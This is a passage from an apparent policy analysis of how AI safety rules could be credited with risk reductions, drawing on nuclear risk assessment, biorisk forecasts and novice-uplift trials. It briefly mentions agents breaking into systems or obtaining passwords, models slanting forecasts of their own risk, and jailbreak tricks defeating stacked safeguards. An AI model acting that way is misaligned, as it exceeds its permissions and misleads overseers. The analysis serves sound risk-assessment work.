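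Their framework starts instead from four groups of features: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as run code), and the areas of society it could affect. For each feature, the assessor considers how it could cause harm through competence or incompetence, and whether removing it would block a dangerous path. The assessor then traces paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from a harm to what would have to be true of the system. Nuclear analysts combine event trees and fault trees in a similar way.

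For each path, the assessor picks a likelihood band and a severity band, records the evidence and assumptions, and enters them in a workbook that produces a report card. A band can span as much as a factor of ten. Bands this wide are reasonable when nobody has failure data, and they discourage false precision. But a safeguard that halves a risk will usually leave it in the same band. In the nuclear example, differences much smaller than a factor of ten determined whether the third power source passed the NRC's screening.

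The framework is most useful for finding paths nobody has considered, which is also what reviewers of the first reactor PRA valued most. It is a method for making estimates, and its value as evidence depends on the inputs assessors have.

### Forecasts of an epidemic, with and without safeguards

The most direct estimates of risk before and after a safeguard come from a survey about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

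The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study in which participants gave a baseline estimate, then revised it for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and for several safeguards. The summary gives the experts' medians.

| Condition | Median chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
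| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaking, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

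An analyst could put these figures into the NRC's formula. The drop from 1.25 to 0.4 percent is 0.85 percentage points, or 850 fewer expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people. The NRC currently values preventing a death at $12.6 million, so this reduction would be worth about $11 billion a year.

However, the inputs are far weaker than those for the third power source. The 0.4 percent is for both measures together, so it does not show how much risk either would remove alone. It also applies only in a world where AI already lets half of all non-experts make a virus. The figure comes from subtracting one median from another, so it may not equal the reduction that a typical expert had in mind. Nobody can check the forecasts by waiting, because it would take about 240 years without an epidemic to reject an annual chance of 1.25 percent with 95 percent confidence.

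One of the conditions came true early. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found in tests that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecasts were stable, the estimate for 2028 should then have risen toward 1.5 percent.

A later survey suggests that it did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people after August 2025 and got a median of 0.3 percent, the same as the original baseline. The comparison is rough because they surveyed a different group and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that forecasters would respond to a real capability the way they predict when it is hypothetical.

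In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The median does not show this disagreement. The NRC asks for means in cost-benefit work, and the mean here would be at least 0.33 percent and could be several times that, depending on how high the top quarter's estimates were.

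### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The forecasters had to guess how much AI would help an untrained person at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They wanted to find the uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using an AI model.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

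The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial was too small to show whether AI made a difference. It recorded only nine successes, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group.

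Other measures suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 69 percent of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the group without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.6.

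Of the quantities in the formula at the start of this section, the trial helps estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds. It covers only part of that chance, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention, or combine the steps into one project. They also used models whose developers had switched off the safety filters, so the trial did not test whether safeguards work.

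### Tasks on a computer

AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a 95 percent range of 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

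The study is limited because ten of the participants answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, and because the researchers could not fully rule out cheating. But the effect is too large for those flaws to explain easily. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less help than the models could give.

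The study also gives one of the few published figures on how well safeguards work. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, even though the models' safeguards were on. The participants were paid volunteers answering test questions, and a developer might well treat a real attacker's requests differently. But the figure is a rough measure of the access factor missing from the cyber models, and it suggests that safeguards in mid-2025 did little to prevent access.

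Tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text, may explain why the same generation of models helped so much on a computer and so little in a laboratory. Consistent with this, participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models for SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. In the same analysis, models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

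Bad advice is much easier to fix than a lack of manual skill, so if bad advice held the novices back, the trial's result could go out of date quickly.

### How far the models have moved

The laboratory trial began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 became available only after six of the trial's eight weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Zhang and colleagues tested models from the same period. All these models are now more than a year old, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

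OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 routine tasks that require interpreting raw laboratory data. It reports improvements as well as tasks on which the models still fall short. The benchmark is closer to bench work than a written exam is, but it tests the AI alone, without a novice doing the lab work.

The newest uplift trial with human participants is much smaller than the one in 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which the developer Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Reflection's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, a competing model. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered one virus and had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

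The 2025 trial measured what AI adds beyond the internet, which is the right comparison for the total effect of AI. Reflection instead compared Beam with another AI model, which is closer to measuring what would change if Beam were released. By the same logic, a rule that kept one model off the market would get credit only for that model's advantage over the models people could still use. Comparing against other models will usually give a smaller number, which will keep shrinking as competitors catch up, even if the total danger is growing.

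The best evidence on laboratory uplift comes from a careful trial of old models, while the evidence on current models comes from tests that leave out laboratory work, novices or both. The 2025 result is therefore not evidence that current models add little risk, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

### What the trial did to the forecasts

The 77 people in the later survey had also predicted the trial's outcome before they knew it, which gives a rare check on expert judgement about AI risk. They included 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

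| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but the error is a reason for caution about any risk model that relies on specialists' estimates. The cyber models also relied on specialists to estimate how much AI would help an attacker, and there was no trial to check those estimates against.

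Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Thirty did not change their estimate, and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 percent of the others did, the median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The forecasters thus thought that making novices five times as successful would roughly double the risk. That ratio is the nearest thing available to a link between a laboratory measurement and a yearly frequency, but it is purely a judgement and depends on things no trial measures, above all how many people want to cause an epidemic.

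### Incidents and the missing count of exposure

An incident in which an AI system helped a criminal or broke into a computer without authorization might serve as a precursor, as a generator failure does for the NRC. Murray and colleagues note that AI already gave malicious actors meaningful help with cyberattacks in 2025.

The records are poor, however. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are not well documented, that developers tend to publicize successes more than failures, and that incident databases rarely describe which AI capabilities were involved. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As attackers adopt AI for ordinary work, it will also become harder to find attacks without AI to use as a baseline.

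New laws should improve incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, such as events that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

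But a list of incidents is only half of what an analyst needs:

*incident rate = number of incidents ÷ number of uses in which one could have happened*

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Suppose a developer reports 10 cases in one year, and 20 the next, of its agents breaking into systems without permission. If the number of agent tasks grew from 1 million to 10 million, the rate fell from 10 cases per million tasks to 2. If the number of tasks grew only to 1.5 million, the rate rose to about 13 cases per million. Readers need the number of tasks to tell whether the agents became safer or more dangerous.

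The same gap prevents several other calculations. An analyst can't compare two developers, because the one with more incidents may simply have more users. An analyst also can't estimate how much a new safeguard lowered the rate if usage changed at the same time. Even a record of no incidents is hard to interpret, because it is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000 if it covers 1,000 tasks, but would rule out anything above about 3 in 100 million if it covers 100 million.

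Someone would also have to choose a unit of exposure. The nuclear industry counts reactor-years, or the number of times a generator was supposed to start. For AI, a one-line question differs greatly from a week of unsupervised work with internet access, and adding them together would make almost any system look safe. A useful count would include only tasks in which the system had both the access and the opportunity to take the harmful action.

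Even with a good incident rate, an analyst would know only how often the first barriers failed. To score an agent's break-in as the NRC scores a precursor, the analyst would also need the chance that the intrusion would have spread or done serious damage if nobody had noticed it, and there is no agreed model for estimating that chance.

### What the 2026 reviews leave unsolved

Jackson and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 22 experts and focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of losing control of AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process of managing AI risk. It attributes the unsolved problems in that process to a lack of scientific agreement, conflicts with established risk management, and developers not following practices that experts already agree on. More research would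 help mainly with the lack of scientific agreement.

Validating the models is the hardest of the scientific problems. Analysts can test a flood model against past floods, but they have no past AI catastrophes to test against, and the models are meant to prevent any. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against randomized trials, as when the novice trial tested forecasts of laboratory success. They also suggest varying the inputs to see which ones change the answer. Neither method can reveal a path to disaster that the model omits.

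Any set of scenarios also leaves out most of the possibilities, so several workshop participants thought current estimates were best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can support a case for acting on a risk, but not a claim that a system is safe enough. Coverage is worst for loss of control, which has no historical cases and no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue to supply the steps of a scenario.

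The reviewers also disagree about how detailed a model should be. More detail can capture how one step depends on another, but ten uncertain inputs form 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most existing models assume that none are. The participants expected several rough models to be more useful than one elaborate one. If models with different assumptions all ranked the same safeguard first, a regulator could have some confidence in the ranking while doubting every dollar figure. That would help the regulator choose between safeguards, but it would not show whether the best one was worth its cost.

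Using AI models in place of scarce experts raises a problem, because the models would be helping to estimate their own risk. A more capable model might give better forecasts but also be better able to slant them.

The workshop did not settle the remaining disputes, which are about who should build the models, who should check them and how often they should be updated. Participants did agree that an organization should not audit a developer that also pays it for other services. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a dangerous scenario before they have a fix, since a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to keep the scenario secret.

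## What a causal model would need before a risk reduction could be credited to an AI rule

The third power source could be credited with reducing risk because an analyst could trace its effect from a grid failure to a dose of radiation. An AI rule would need a similar causal chain. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes analysts can list a system's failures in advance, which they can't do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. A complete model is therefore not possible for now, but an incomplete one can be enough to credit a rule if the links between its requirement and the harm it is meant to prevent are sound.

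| Nuclear calculation | AI counterpart | What credit requires |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | A defined harmful event | One definition that all analysts use |
| Initiating events | People who start an attack, or tasks in which an AI system could go wrong | A list, with a yearly rate for each entry |
| Pumps, generators and containment | Safeguards, and the difficulty of the attack itself | Measured failure rates, including joint failures |
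| The new equipment | Whatever the rule makes developers do | An input that the rule changes, measured with and without it |
| A class of similar plants | A class of similar developers | Evidence that one result holds for the whole class |
| MACCS | A model of deaths and losses per event | Estimates that include rare extremes |
| The plant without the rule | Safeguards that companies would keep anyway | Estimates with no credit and with full credit |
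| SPAR models | A model that the regulator runs itself | Access to developers' data |

### What counts as the event, and how often it begins

Engineers can tell whether a reactor core has been damaged, and the damage comes before any harm to the public. AI analysts have no agreed equivalent to core damage. California's SB 53 covers events that kill more than 50 people, while Williams and colleagues asked forecasters about epidemics that kill more than 100,000. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report (Righetti, 2025), uses epidemics that kill more than 10,000 within three years. Nobody can add or compare estimates based on such different events.

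An earlier event might work better, such as someone outside an authorized laboratory making a virus that could cause an epidemic. Analysts could then estimate how often that happens without first agreeing on how many people would die.

The next requirement is a list of initiating events. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Righetti estimates a rate for one entry on such a list, an attempt by one to five people to start an epidemic. In this estimate, about 0.3 per million people with laboratory biology doctorates would try each year, as would about 0.03 per million science graduates. Each rate could be anywhere from a tenth of that figure to ten times it.

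These rates can also change quickly. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This conclusion is less certain about the number of attempts than about their chance of success. Past attempts are therefore a weaker guide to the future than past grid failures are.

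### Barriers with more than one way through

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. AI has helped most with planning, where the main barrier is information. If the physical stages stay as hard as before, the chance of completing an attack may barely rise.

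However, a stage is a weaker barrier if there are several ways through it. Suppose an attacker can try all three routes through a stage, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. The attacker then has a 27 percent chance of getting through. A rule that closed one route completely would lower that to 19 percent, so it should get credit for 8 percentage points, not 10.

A developer's safeguards are barriers too. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, checking who opens an account and monitoring what users do. An auditor would need to measure how often a determined person gets past each one. Anterola and colleagues also want data on stolen accounts and stolen model weights, and they warn that some of these figures may not be publicly available.

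The researchers' model of cyberattacks combines all this into one multiplier for exposure. It is 1 when the public can use a model through the developer's servers, lower when access is restricted, and possibly higher when anyone can download the weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. The researchers assumed these multipliers and don't claim that any existing program reaches that figure, but an auditor could at least test whether one does.

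### Why one developer can't stand for the rest

An analyst can tell which input to the causal model will change if a rule requires that no more than 5 percent of skilled testers get dangerous help, but not if it only requires "stronger safeguards." Rules on staff training or safety culture, much like the NRC's fitness-for-duty rules, affect the risk only through several steps that nobody has measured.

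The NRC can let one plant represent a class because repairing one reactor doesn't make its neighbor more likely to melt down. With AI, an attacker whom one developer turns away can go to another. Suppose four of five equally capable models refuse every dangerous request and the fifth refuses none. The average refusal rate is 80 percent, but an attacker who tries them all always gets help. The analyst therefore has to look at the most permissive model that is capable enough for the task, even if the rule doesn't cover it. Developers that publish their models' weights also need a separate class, because they can't monitor users or withdraw the model later.

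### The consequence model, the baseline and the regulator's own model

Righetti uses natural outbreaks to estimate deaths per epidemic and gets an average of about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Much of the average in the historical studies comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million, so the average depends heavily on how a study treats extreme cases.

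*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a simulation that scores AI misuse in expected casualties per incident and per year. *Dark Speculation* (2025) combines written scenarios with numerical estimates, modeled on how the US government collects data on terrorism insurance. Both would give a regulator a clearer method but not better data.

The baseline is also hard to establish. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that variable biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it difficult to measure what AI adds.

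Finally, the regulator must be able to run the model. The NRC asks its analysts to document a risk calculation in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and to have PRA specialists review it independently. AI developers hold much of the necessary data. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. That would be a good start, but a regulator without its own model would still find it hard to test a developer's assumptions.

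Some of the reasoning may also have to stay secret. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at about 20 percent, based partly on private conversations, and withholds some details because they are sensitive. A regulator would need people with clearance to check such numbers.

### A hypothetical rule against biological misuse

Suppose a regulator requires developers of the most capable models to adopt stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The benefit is

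*averted deaths per year = attempts per year × share using covered models × fall in the chance of success × deaths per success*

where covered models are those the rule applies to, and success means causing an epidemic.

A scenario from Righetti can supply most of the inputs. In it, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory trial, and it helps people write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Before any further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

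Multiplying Righetti's population figures by the attempt rates in this scenario gives about five attempts a year worldwide. About 0.26 percent of them would cause an epidemic with AI's help and about 0.04 percent without it, so AI adds roughly 0.2 percentage points. The other inputs are invented. Half of the attackers use covered models, and the new safeguards remove half of what AI adds:

*5 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 2.5 million = 6,250 deaths averted per year*

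At the NRC's current $12.6 million per death prevented, that is worth about $79 billion a year.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Deaths averted per year if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 625 to 62,500 |
| Share using covered models | 20% | 50% | 80% | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| Fall in chance of success, percentage points | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1,250 to 11,250 |
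| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 10 million | 250 to 25,000 |

With every input at its low value, the rule averts 2 deaths a year. With every input at its high value, it averts 720,000.

Those extremes are unlikely because all four inputs would have to be at their limits together. Suppose the inputs vary independently, and each follows a lognormal distribution with 90 percent of its values between the low and high figures. The middle 90 percent of the results then runs from about 36 to 40,000 deaths a year, a factor of 1,100. For the third power source, the middle 90 percent spanned a factor of 100.

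Most of the uncertainty in the dollar figure comes from two inputs, the number of attempts and the number of deaths per epidemic. If a regulator learned the other two inputs exactly, the uncertainty factor would fall only from 1,100 to about 670. Even an excellent trial of the safeguards would therefore leave the dollar figure almost as uncertain.

The decision is less sensitive to the inputs than the dollar figure is. Suppose the rule costs $500 million a year. The benefit is still $7.9 billion if only attempts are at their low value, and $3.2 billion if only deaths per epidemic are low. The benefit falls below the cost if both are low, or if the rule barely reduces an attempt's chance of success, even with all the other inputs at their central values. The reduction could be that small if AI gives little help in a laboratory, which the 2025 trial could not rule out for the models of that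 time, or if companies already have equally good safeguards. A trial of the safeguards could therefore change the decision even though it would barely narrow the estimate.

### Credit for the safeguards that companies already have

The figure of 6,250 deaths includes no credit for voluntary safeguards. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes several, including formal capability thresholds at Google DeepMind and real-time filtering at Anthropic. Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of requests related to biological weapons.

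If companies' voluntary safeguards get full credit, the rule is credited only with the difference between what it requires and what companies would do anyway. The required safeguards still remove half of the risk AI adds among users of covered models.

| Share of AI's added risk that existing safeguards remove | Deaths averted by the rule per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 6,250 | $79 billion |
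| Full credit, 10 percent | 5,000 | $63 billion |
| Full credit, 40 percent | 1,250 | $16 billion |
| Full credit, 50 percent or more | 0 | $0 |

The evidence doesn't show which row is right. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had little trouble with the safeguards of mid-2025, which suggests a small credit. Meta's figure seems to suggest a large one, but a refusal rate measures the share of requests refused, not the share of attackers stopped. If each request had an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 versions would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Monitoring could stop that person before the fiftieth try, so the regulator would need to know how often it does.

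Under the NRC's criteria, a voluntary measure deserves more credit when it is backed by a written commitment. California's SB 53 provides something similar by letting the state penalize a developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category from its framework in February 2026, after an earlier version had left the threshold undecided. The company kept testing for the danger but didn't commit to a result that would trigger safeguards. Full credit would be too generous unless something made the safeguards hard to withdraw.

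### How much would the rule have to prevent?

If the rule costs $500 million a year and the event would do $1 trillion of harm, the break-even calculation is

*$500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0005*

The rule has to cut the yearly probability of the event by 0.05 percentage points, which would prevent one event every 2,000 years on average. At the NRC's value per death, $1 trillion corresponds to about 80,000 deaths, slightly fewer than the low value in the example.

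Whether that is plausible depends on the risk before the rule. To break even, the rule would have to remove about 5 percent of the risk if the yearly probability were 1.05 percent, and a third if it were 0.15 percent. At 0.02 percent, the bottom of Righetti's range for a world without the added AI capabilities, a rule that removed all of the risk would still not break even.

In the example's central case, the rule passes easily because the safeguards cut the yearly probability by 0.25 percentage points. With half an attempt per year instead of five, they cut it by 0.025 points and the rule fails. The result depends on the number of attempts, much as the result for the industrial gauges depended on the number of incidents.

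Evidence for such a claim would have to come from the separate inputs:

- For attempts, police and intelligence agencies could supply counts of plots, including failed ones. Developers could add the accounts they closed for seeking help with weapons, although many of those users may never have planned an attack.
- For the share using covered models, investigators could record which AI systems suspects had used.
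- For the fall in success, researchers could compare people who have only the internet, people who also have a safeguarded model, and people who have the same model without safeguards.

The laboratory comparison would have to be large. If 11 percent of participants succeeded with the unrestricted model and 6 percent with the safeguarded one, researchers would need about 490 people in each of those two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be more than three times the size of the whole 2025 trial. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes studies with human participants as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Cheaper tests could show how often skilled testers get past the safeguards, but someone would still have to estimate how much the help they got would raise the chance of success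 in a laboratory.

### Attackers adapt and models change

Blocked attackers may switch models, so analysts have to base the share of attackers using covered models on what attackers do after the rule takes effect. They also have to measure the fall in attackers' success against the next best model those attackers can get. If that model is just as good, the rule gets no credit.

Delay can still have value. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend one month on such an attack, about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. If this estimate, which comes partly from bomb plots and an expert survey, also holds for biological attacks, a safeguard that only made attackers work longer could stop many of them. A regulator can include adaptation in the causal model only if it regularly checks what AI models the rule doesn't cover can do.

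The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in any of ten tries, while Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, completed it in six of ten. An analysis that took a year could be out of date before the regulator published it.

One remedy is to make the credit expire. The NRC adds up the benefits of new equipment over decades, but an AI regulator could credit a safeguard for one year and repeat the test after every major release. The regulator could also require a result, such as a maximum rate at which testers get dangerous help, and let developers change the technique they use to achieve it. Repeated testing would keep the safeguard figures current, but it would help less with the estimate of laboratory uplift because trials with human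 participants take months.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a model has three safeguards, and each misses 10 percent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, all three miss only 1 request in 1,000. But if 2 percent of requests use a trick that defeats all three, about 21 in 1,000 get through. An analyst who assumed independence would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 20.

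Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup generators, but they can't easily test a plant against thousands of hurricanes. AI developers can attack all their safeguards at once, thousands of times, and count how often all of them fail together, so they don't have to multiply separate failure rates.

But the measured rate may not last. Once someone publishes a trick that works, every attacker can use it the same day, possibly against several developers' models. The regulator would also have to know how often such tricks appear and how quickly developers block them.

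### Loss of control and the nuclear precedent

For loss of control, the method fails early because analysts have no agreed list of initiating events to assign rates to. Anterola and colleagues conclude that it isn't currently feasible to model the paths to harm from AI that automates AI research. They instead propose a threshold based on speed, which a model crosses if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. A regulator could use that threshold to decide when to act, but not to estimate how much risk an action removes.

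The first reactor PRAs also missed important accidents, and an incomplete list can still help with the accidents on it. This applies to narrow AI failures, such as an agent obtaining passwords it was not supposed to use, because developers can count those cases and test whether a restriction prevents them. But preventing them doesn't justify crediting the restriction with a lower probability of human extinction, because nobody has established how often such failures lead to extinction.

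The history of nuclear PRA is also a reason to be patient with AI risk models. More than thirty years passed between the first fault trees and the Commission's 1995 policy on using PRA, and AI researchers have been building comparable models for only a few years.

But time alone may not be enough. The NRC's safety goals still leave out sabotage because the NRC has no attack rate for it, and estimating the risk of AI misuse requires the same kind of number. The NRC therefore mostly regulates sabotage, the nuclear risk most like AI misuse, without calculating how much risk a rule removes.

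### What a regulator could credit soon

Crediting an AI rule with a risk reduction is most realistic for narrow kinds of misuse that already happen often. Cybercrime is the best candidate because analysts can compare a causal model's estimates with breach reports, insurance claims and the results of simulated attacks. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

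They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in losses. That figure isn't ready to use in a rule, because it depends on assumed inputs and leaves out AI's help to defenders. About 73 percent of it comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defenders' use of AI is most mature. But a regulator could improve such an estimate within a few years by using data on actual losses. If developers adopted a safeguard at different times, the regulator could also compare misuse of their models before and after adoption, while checking whether attackers had simply moved elsewhere.

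For biological misuse, a regulator could credit a percentage reduction in one step of the causal chain before it could credit averted deaths. If a trial showed that safeguards cut laboratory success from 11 to 6 percent, the regulator could say that they removed half of the added success in that setting, without knowing how many people will attempt an attack or how deadly a virus would be. It could also use the result to compare two safeguards against the same threat, but not to compare biological safeguards with cyber safeguards or to say that the benefit exceeds the cost.

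Crediting an AI rule with an absolute reduction in the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is much further off. Anterola and colleagues argue that analysts in cybersecurity can correct a wrong estimate against data. Analysts have no such data on attempts, success rates or deaths for biological attacks. Crediting a rule with reducing the risk of loss of control is further off still.

A regulator can make some rules before it has a full causal model. When an NRC analyst lacks the data for a calculation, the guidelines call for the analyst to explain what data someone would have to collect. The NRC also counts improvements in knowledge as a benefit in their own right. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to require usage counts, safeguard test results and reports of near misses. The regulator could justify that rule on the grounds that the data would improve later decisions, without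 inventing a number of deaths averted.

### A required floor that needs no calculated reduction

The other option is to require a minimum level of safety without estimating how much risk the requirement removes. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. In nuclear regulation, the fixed requirement is adequate protection.

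Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger of this kind for cyberattacks. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. Because the trigger is based on the model doing something earlier models could not, it would remain justified even if the harm estimates were wrong. For biology, they found no test that covers the whole attack, leaves room for models to improve, and has support from several independent groups. A biological trigger would have to rely on a less complete set of tests or on expert judgement.

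A floor would let a regulator act without knowing how many attackers there are, and a developer could not avoid it by choosing favorable inputs for a risk model. But a floor includes no method for deciding how strict it should be, so a regulator could set it so low that it changes nothing, or so high that it blocks useful research for little gain. Outsiders would have trouble challenging either choice, as they do with the NRC's "adequate protection" standard.

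An AI floor would also be harder to verify than many engineering requirements. Touzet and colleagues note that developers can't fully explain how their models work, which makes firm guarantees difficult. The floor would probably be a set of tests that a model and its safeguards must pass, and passing would show only that the testers had not found a way to defeat the safeguards.

A shared minimum safety standard would also need legal authority, like the authority the Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC to require adequate protection. SB 53 sets no such standard, so a developer can comply even if its own framework is weak. Legislators would have to decide who sets the minimum, who tests models against it, and what happens to a model that fails.
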